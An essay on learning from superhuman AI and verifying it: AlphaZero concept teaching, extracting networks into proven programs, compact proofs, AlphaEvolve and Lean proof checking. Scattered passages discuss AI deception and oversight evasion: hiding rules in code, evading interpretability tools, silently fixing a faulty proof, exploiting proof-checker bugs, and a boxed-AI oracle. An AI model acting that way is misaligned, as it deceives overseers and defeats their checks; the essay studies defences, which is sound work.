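The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations covered. In the layer they studied most, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they used, the main directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

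Because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, success with people would not mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. The novelty filter compares games, so it may let through ideas that players already understand but that seldom appear in their games.

### Four grandmasters

The students were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles of some kind. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. There were no written explanations, so the grandmasters had to work out each concept from the examples, much as Michie's apprentice would.

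Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, without saying whose they are. The number of puzzles each player saw implies the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 5 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 3 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 2 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 1 |

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn move weakens the black king's position enough that, in one continuation, it is worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.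 A grandmaster who studied another concept, valuing space over material, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in one afterwards. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably had not learned the concept.

All four players improved, but the evidence is weak. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The study describes no control group, such as grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions, so the improvement might have come from practice, from easier puzzles in the final round, or from a general sense of how AlphaZero plays. The experiment with student networks did include such a comparison.

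The scoring also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. In the final round, grandmasters often mentioned that move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. But agreeing with AlphaZero in a puzzle is not the same as winning more games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept when they published the work in PNAS as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. The experiment has the form that ultra-strong learning requires, and its result is encouraging, but showing that the lessons caused the gains would take a larger trial with a control group.

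### Are some concepts beyond us?

Other researchers reported at the 2025 NeurIPS conference that the deeper layers of a chess network drift away from human concepts. Those layers are closest to the choice of move, so an explanation that uses only familiar concepts may leave out much of what determines the move. This finding is consistent with the work on AlphaZero, in which researchers searched late layers for unfamiliar ideas, because a network can move away from the concepts people have now and still use concepts they could learn.

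Whether people could learn all of a machine's concepts is an open question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the set of concepts a machine uses with the set people understand. People could learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good explanation. The paper calls those that people could never understand "alien concepts". If much of a network's computation depends on alien concepts, attempts to explain it will fail however good the methods become.

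Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to the behavior of any intelligence within some class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. To do so, people may need a great deal of time, concise explanations, and tools to extend their memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this view as a conjecture, give no arguments for it, and leave it to others to define the class of intelligences it covers.

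Optimists draw an analogy with computing. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand one another. But a person can simulate a program without understanding it. With enough paper, someone could carry out every multiplication in AlphaZero's network and arrive at its move, yet understand the move no better than Berliner and Day understood Thompson's table. In Michie's terms, the program would be executable by a person but not intelligible.

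A better argument for optimism is that networks generalise. A network that plays well in positions it has never seen must have found regularities, and an explanation can describe regularities more briefly than a list of cases could. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression in this way, but they add that a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. In the queen-and-rook ending, for example, the rules of chess and a search procedure are a far shorter description than four million table entries, but they don't help a player at the board. A person needs a description of the right kind and size, and the existence of regularities does not guarantee one.

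Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from calculation. Schut and colleagues point out that it can choose complicated positions that a person would avoid for fear of making a mistake. They accept that nobody can teach this capacity, though people may still learn ideas that AlphaZero found by using it. A student can therefore learn these ideas and still be a weaker player than AlphaZero.

### New words, and models that teach

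In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as AI overtakes people in more fields. They describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", so they use "alien" to mean unfamiliar, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to mean incomprehensible. They propose inventing words for machine concepts, much as chess players coined "fork" and "pin". New words would also discourage researchers from assuming that a machine's concept, such as its idea of a good answer, is the same as theirs.

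As a demonstration, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word stood for what the model treated as a good response, and researchers used it in prompts to see what such responses were like. Other new words let them control the length and variety of the model's responses.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe a new idea at length in existing words instead of coining a new one, but argue that long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine with other ideas. They also acknowledge that having a word for something does not mean understanding it. Their demonstration shows that a new word can usefully affect a model, but it is harder to show that a person has learned what the word means to the model.

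Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model do the teaching. Over a long conversation, it would track what a person knows and finds confusing, and choose its explanations to suit. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, then design puzzles for that weakness and answer questions about them. Being able to ask questions would be a real improvement, because the grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves.

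It would also be hard to evaluate, since each conversation depends on the student as well as the model. The grandmasters' lessons came from a method that the researchers ran on AlphaZero's network and search, but here people would have to rely on the AI's account of itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may miss important behavior in a deceptive model, and that methods which inspect the network directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. They suggest combining the two by altering parts of the network during the conversation and checking whether the model's explanations fit the results. They have not yet shown that this would catch a deceptive model.

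### From a lesson to a check

Learning a heuristic does not verify it. A grandmaster who agrees with AlphaZero on 7 of 12 new puzzles has learned something about 12 positions, while chess has around 10⁵⁰ by the estimate van Emden and Vellino use. The heuristic may fail in positions that neither the player nor the machine has encountered, and a student can pick up a teacher's flaws. Superhuman Go programs, for instance, have turned out to have serious blind spots.

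The student also doesn't know whether the lesson covers everything the machine uses. Schut and colleagues looked for one concept at a time, each as a single direction in the network, and they note that a plan may depend on several concepts and that some concepts may take more complicated forms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one that also matches its internal steps. A lesson can raise a student's score without providing either kind of explanation. A self-improving AI might teach its owners a hundred sound heuristics and still decide to change its own code based on one it hadn't taught them.

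For the queen-and-rook ending, a computer can check a proposed rule by playing it from each of the four million positions and comparing the results with Thompson's table. The table may itself contain errors, and the only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to validate such a database was to build another from scratch and compare the two. Neither check requires anyone to understand why the moves are good. But testing a rule this way requires it to be exact enough for a computer to run, whereas the grandmasters gained a better feel for certain positions from their puzzles.

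## Can learned heuristics be turned into programs or proofs?

A program can be run on any number of cases, and people can sometimes prove facts about it that hold for all of them. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes turning what neural networks learn into programs. After a network learns a skill in the usual way, an AI would rewrite the learned algorithm as ordinary code and formally prove that the code meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote the paper, call the result *proof-carrying code*, a term from George Necula's 1998 thesis, and they want powerful computers built to run only such code. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker, which can be very small. One checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python.

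Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning, but not at running what they have learned. Training improves a network through tiny changes to its weights, whereas changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it. Once training ends, the network is a fixed calculation, and they see no reason why conventional software could not do the same job as efficiently. They therefore expect no loss of performance from switching to conventional software, and predict that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, a prediction they call controversial.

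The proposal needs a program that does the same job as the network but is much more orderly, and a way to find it. Printing the network as a Python program that performs billions of multiplications is trivial, but that program is as hard to understand as the weights.

Some researchers translate a trained network into a program. Others search directly among readable programs, usually with a language model suggesting the code. Both approaches still require someone to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss both translation and having an AI write the code directly, but they worry that an AI able to write down everything it knows might have to be as capable as a person, and so arrive too late to help with safety.

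### From a network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the translation for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers, called its hidden state, as a memory. At step i it computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output, and f and g are themselves small networks.

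Their system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that gets every test example right. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form, rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number, and records the hidden states that occur as the network runs. For a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which encode two binary digits: the digit to output and the digit to carry. Once the clusters are labelled, f and g can be written as lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce them.

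The resulting program is a loop with two rules. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. This is ordinary school addition, done in binary. The simplification step makes the programs much easier to read. The program for adding up the last five numbers was full of constants such as 198 and 483 before this step, and afterwards it just stored the last five numbers and added them.

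MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to infer a program from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Language models have since improved so much that the comparison means little, but MIPS's failures are still informative. It extracted binary addition but not addition in any base from 3 to 7, and it could not extract a rule for the largest number seen so far. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred in translating a network into a program. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and then no formula fitted. Others stored information as continuous quantities, which do not form clusters.

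For the adder, Michaud and colleagues also carried out the last step of the proposal. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. They had to do this part by hand.

The proof is about the program, but the evidence about the network is weaker. There are about a million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, and each test batch contained 65,536 examples. A network that got exactly one pair wrong would pass a random batch about 94% of the time. So the program and the network could both pass every test and still give different answers for some pair.

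The same gap exists whenever one system learns to imitate another. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) converts a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a choice. An engineer can follow the tree and use it to help design the network's rewards. But the tree is fitted to the network's choices in a sample of situations, and it may choose differently from the network in others.

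### Proofs about the network itself

One can also leave the network as it is and prove that it performs well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 tiny transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers worked out that the network does this by giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copying whichever number gets the most attention.

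The goal was to prove theorems of the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, which is impractical for anything much larger. Another proof needs less computation because it uses the way attention mixes its inputs. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. Other proofs reduce the computation further by grouping together the numbers well below the largest, or by replacing parts of the network with simple approximations.

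| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| The same, with small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with two parts approximated | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation further loses much more.

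Shorter proofs need fuller understanding because a proof must allow for the worst case in anything it does not calculate. Suppose part of the network adds a small amount to every possible answer. If we know that it adds nearly the same amount to each, the proof can ignore it. Otherwise, the proof must allow for the possibility that it always favors a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to handle the copying step with little computation, and they also could not explain how its weights do the copying. Among networks tested with the same kind of proof, those that fitted the simplified description better tended to get higher guarantees.

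The explanation leaves out "noise", small deviations with no known pattern. If 100 deviations of size 0.01 are independent, they typically add up to about 0.1 because most of them cancel, but in the worst case they add up to 1. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of deviations, while the worst case grows with the number itself. The gap can be much wider when deviations pass through several multiplications. Gross and colleagues found that approximating each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately made the worst case orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which left a guarantee close to zero. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the noise cancels. Their networks had only one layer, far fewer than large models have.

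Even so, unlike most other methods, this one could let people accept explanations from an AI they do not trust. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a verifier that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A bad explanation can weaken the bound, but the bound remains true. However, it covers only average accuracy on a chosen set of inputs, and a network that is right 95% of the time may be wrong in the cases that matter most.

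### How small is small enough?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, now pursues a less demanding goal than a guaranteed bound. It wants to estimate accurately how well a network performs, using the network's weights rather than a sample of its answers. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, called the "matching sampling principle". Under this conjecture, one can use the structure of a computation to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling would. An estimate can assume that small errors cancel, as they usually do, but a proof has to allow for the case where they add up.

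In January 2026, ARC released a set of neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as test cases. *AlgZoo* examines three networks that try to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The network for lists of two numbers has 10 weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000. The researchers could calculate that error rate directly from the weights. The network for lists of three has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time, and the researchers think they more or less fully understand it.

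The network for lists of ten has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. Five of its 16 units have recognisable jobs, such as tracking the largest number so far, or the largest when one particular entry is left out. Most of the other 11 are densely connected, and the researchers could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would regard matching random sampling with the same amount of computing as a major research breakthrough. In August, ARC's head of research still described such networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret" (Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*). ARC has also developed estimation methods for networks with random weights and launched a public contest to improve them.

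Models with billions of weights are much further from full explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's new executive director calls GPT-5.6 "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Researchers can measure how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The director thinks such explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

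ARC sets a high standard. Interpretability researchers learn useful things about parts of very large models, and finding one dangerous mechanism may not require understanding the rest. But turning a network into a verified program requires understanding nearly all of it, and in 2026 specialists could not do that for a few hundred weights.

### Searching for programs instead

If nobody can translate the network into a program, perhaps the AI should search for a program from the start. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, does this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to propose changes to some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator, usually supplied by the user. The system produces code, although the language model that writes it is as unreadable as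 any other.

One of its early successes was a heuristic for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processors are idle can't accept more work, so those processors go to waste. For each machine with room for a job, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use and m the share of its free memory. The heuristic gives the machine a score of

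−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg chooses the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.25 and scores −2.5. Another with 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125, and scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, whose free cores and memory stay in balance. The second would have been left with 56 gigabytes free but only 2 cores. The last two terms favor this balance, because m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room.

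Google tested the heuristic in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it across its data centres. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and had been running for over a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced it. The engineers preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and because they could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour. This is good evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that code need not perform worse, though the job was narrow and had a clear measure of success.

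The formula does not show why it suits Google's mixture of jobs. A common packing rule does the opposite of the first two terms and picks the fullest machine that still has room. The engineers used simulation and measurement to learn which approach is better for those jobs. The design also limits the damage from a bad heuristic. Borg rules out machines that cannot run the job before it scores the rest, so a poor score wastes capacity but cannot make Borg place a job where it does not fit.

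### What followed

AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The change sped up that step by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a modest form of self-improvement. Engineers can inspect the new code, but the network it helps train is no more readable than before.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had improved the storage rules of Google's Spanner database, reducing the amount of data written for each request by 20%. It had also found better rules for managing computer caches in two days, which had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a "counterintuitive" circuit design that went into its next AI chips. Engineers can use a circuit they don't find intuitive if they have a way to check that it computes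 the right thing. Several other projects improved neural networks, including one for correcting errors in DNA sequences, so there too people could read only the recipe for the network, not what it had learned.

In July, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. Beyer (2026) describes it as taking a baseline algorithm and a goal and returning "human-readable, optimized code". *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. These systems still need a lot of expert help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

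Readable code does not always contain a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, the best program typically had 70% more numerical constants than the starting program. A reviewer can see that a constant changed from 0.35 to 0.37, but the only reason for the change may be that the score went up.

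On programming problems with hidden tests, some of those gains did not carry over. Two of the four systems did worse on the hidden tests for at least 30% of the problems they tried, even as their visible scores improved. On one problem, a system's hidden result fell by 1,610 rating points while its visible score rose, and another system's hidden result rose by 1,606 points.

In work published in November 2026, Google replaced tests with proofs. Teams of agents running on Gemini 4 searched for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources, including one for studying nuclear fusion. Nobody could test the resulting circuits, because they are too large to run on today's quantum processors or simulate on ordinary computers. Google therefore required a proof of every result in Lean, a proof checker, and agents could add an idea to their shared notebook only after it had passed, according to Infobae's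 *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). The agents wrote both the programs and the proofs, and Lean checked that each program did its task within the stated resources (Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026)). The resources needed fell by a factor of 11.8 for the fusion circuit and 290 for a routine that computes arcsines.

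This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. One large difference is that the agents searched for new programs rather than extracting an algorithm from their own weights. They did so in a field where people could say exactly what a correct answer was.

### Too long to read, too good to be true

Some skills may have no short program. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and needs only one bit of information from each. A program containing that information would fill 125 gigabytes, or roughly three billion lines of code, more than 300,000 times as many as seL4 has. AI can now write proofs far faster than the people who verified seL4, and nobody has to read a program that a proof checker has accepted. But the experiments with tiny transformers suggest that a proof of manageable length depends on finding structure, and a skill that consists largely of exceptions may have little.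 A narrow job should need only a small part of what a large model knows, so there is good reason to extract one skill at a time.

Goodhart's law applies to explanations too. If an AI writes a thousand accounts of how it makes decisions and its owners keep the most convincing, they have selected for persuasiveness, not necessarily for accuracy. Compact proofs resist this pressure, but ARC's estimates aren't guaranteed to. Training a network against an interpretability tool can teach it to evade the tool instead of removing the problem. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low, so its plan calls for an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure.

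### Does the program have to match the network?

People who favor extraction have a good reply to many of these doubts. If the program replaces the network, the two don't need to agree. Users of the binary adder don't need to know whether the original network would have added one pair in a million incorrectly, because the proof covers the program they are using.

ARC never worked out what most of the units in the 432-weight network do, but the part they understood gave them an idea for building a network by hand. The handmade network has 22 units, while the original has 16. It would fail as a translation of the original, but it is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the original.

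Replacing the network with a program also removes some opportunities for deception. An AI that answers questions one at a time can save a bad answer for the one occasion when it matters, whereas a program's code fixes in advance how it will treat every case, and its owners can test it on cases that its author never saw. A special rule for one customer's jobs would be easy to notice in a formula with four terms, but an AI could easily hide it in a million lines of code.

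The reply works when the program can be judged without consulting the network. Addition has an exact definition, and Google can measure how much computing capacity it recovers. The reply works best when mistakes also do little harm, as with a heuristic that only ranks machines already known to be suitable. For translating a novel or deciding which experiment to run next, the best available description of good performance may be "what the network does". The program's owners then still have to check its fidelity to the network, on whatever sample they can manage.

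The problem also returns if the program is noticeably worse than the network, because the owners will be tempted to switch back. The reply applies only to the job the program takes over. Google's scheduling formula is safe to run regardless of what the model that proposed it was like, but the next version of that model is still a file of weights.

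## What can non-AI verifiers certify, and what do they leave out?

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of work that people can judge without relying on the network that produced it. Lean, which checked Google's quantum circuits, is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft more than a decade ago, originally to check software.

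Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "whole number" or "list". Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. Lean's *kernel*, a small part of the program, works out the type of f(a) by fixed rules and compares it with B. If a is a proof of something other than A, its type doesn't match the type f takes, and the kernel rejects f(a).

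Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this form. People and AIs write short commands called tactics, such as one for simplifying both sides of an equation, and programs expand them into the full expression. Those programs can be complicated and full of mistakes. *Trust*, an online guide to Lean, explains that users don't have to trust them, because a tactic must produce a proof that the kernel can check. The same is true if a neural network chooses the tactics.

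### Proofs from a model nobody could inspect

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found a flow that starts smoothly and then speeds up without limit in a finite time. The search took 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Outsiders could not examine the model behind the search, which OpenAI was still training. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check nevertheless gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

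They have learned much less from it. OpenAI's system produced a verified theorem but conveyed little of what it had learned. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes a dense, 166-page paper and reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's view that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

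When a paper accompanies the code, Lean's acceptance of the code does not show that the argument in the paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. An AI that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it has an incentive to replace a bad argument without reporting the fault.

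Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. One step in the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Another step in the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they agree that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The differences don't matter to people who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but they do matter to people who hope to learn the AI's methods from the paper, because the Lean check does not cover the paper's arguments.

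### Is it the right statement?

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D. A and B are statements that smooth flows stay smooth, and C and D that they can break down. OpenAI's agents established C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Someone who hears only that the equations "blow up" might think this happens without an outside force. To rule out subtler mismatches, an expert has to compare the Lean definitions of terms such as "smooth force" and "finite energy" with the official wording. This takes work, but definitions are usually far shorter than proofs.

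Definitions can also make a theorem misleading. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) presents a two-line file that appears to prove 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines addition of whole numbers as multiplication, so the theorem states that 1 × 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepted this true statement, but Lean still displayed it as 1 + 0 = 0, and the file passed all the official checks of the time.

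Lean now has a tool called comparator that catches this trick. The owners write a "challenge" file containing the statement and its definitions, and the AI submits its proof separately. Comparator builds the AI's code in a sandbox, checks that its statement and all the definitions match the challenge file, and rejects proofs that rely on unapproved axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

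This advice is not yet standard practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that AI-generated code is informative only after certain tests have been run, and that for many of these papers nobody had yet run them systematically. Three of the papers without Lean code had already been retracted because of a sign error.

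### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is a program too, and one serious bug can make it useless as a check. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of one contradiction can be made to accept a proof of any statement, true or false.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which claims that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the kernel failed to check some parts of a definition that seemed to play no role, so it missed an ill-formed expression there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July.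 Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parts that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression the official kernel had not checked.

If each of two checkers misses one error in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error only once in a million. A second checker therefore protects very well against honest mistakes, but less well against a search that keeps whatever passes both checkers, because such a search selects for the errors that both miss.

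Other bugs came to light that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One of Selsam's involved the 32-bit counter that Lean uses to track how many times a program refers to a piece of data. Such a counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. On a computer with enough memory, an attacker could force this, corrupt the kernel's data, and prove a contradiction. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that received Lean's blue check marks because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text strings.

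Triggering the kernel bugs required inputs that no mathematician would write by accident. An AI selected for getting its proofs accepted might find such inputs, and AI models helped find all of these bugs.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. Since October, Lean has come with four besides the official one, and users can run a proof through all of them with one command. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and con-leche runs as written. A faulty compiler could break the second condition, so there is also a version in the programming language Rust, which uses a different compiler. Con-leche is still fast, checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

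Con-leche has no learned parts, but Claude wrote it and its consistency proof, under close supervision from the developer Joachim Breitner, so it is not strictly an external verifier for Claude's own work. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. It therefore makes sense to check Claude's proofs with con-leche alongside other kernels rather than in place of them. The other kernels are not fully independent either. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) is a partly verified checker whose development had already exposed one soundness bug, but it shared the Collatz bug because it had copied that part of its design from the official kernel.

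### Proofs too long to read

Some proofs were too long for people to read long before AI could write proofs. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives several examples. In 2016 a computer proved that anyone who colours the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue must give three numbers with a² + b² = c² the same colour. The proof fills 200 terabytes, and rechecking it takes a computing cluster about two days. A proof about another colouring problem fills 2 petabytes. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, took a few hundred pages in English but half a million lines in formal code, which expand to hundreds of millions of logical steps. A person who checked 1,000 steps an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years to check 300 million.

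Philosophers began arguing about proofs that rely on computers after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the four-colour theorem empirical knowledge, like a measurement, because believing it required evidence that the machine was reliable. Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, noting that mathematicians rely on memory in any long proof without first testing it experimentally. He argued that people may rely on a computer in the same way when it carries out reasoning they understand, unless they have a reason to doubt it.

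A proof checker's verdict qualifies because the checker is always applying a known rule to a known step, but a neural network's verdict does not, because nobody can say what reasoning the network is carrying out. Burge's argument therefore extends to a proof written by an unreadable AI if a readable program has checked it. The argument makes an exception when there is reason for doubt, and the events of 2026 make that exception matter more, since an AI with an incentive to exploit the checker is such a reason. Answering that doubt requires the kind of evidence Tymoczko had in mind, such as the checker's version number and its record under attack.

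### A box with one bit of output

A proof checker could also limit what a dangerous AI can tell people. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob points out that its answers could manipulate people. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, cuts its answers to a few bits, and controls when they arrive, since a delay could also carry a message. Bob still worries that even a short answer about which policy is better could steer people towards disaster.

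Alice finally proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and the AI sends a proof of it to a verifier inside the box. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys it, so nobody reads the proof. Bob concedes that this might work. If the verifier is sound, a 1 means the theorem is true, whatever the AI's goals are.

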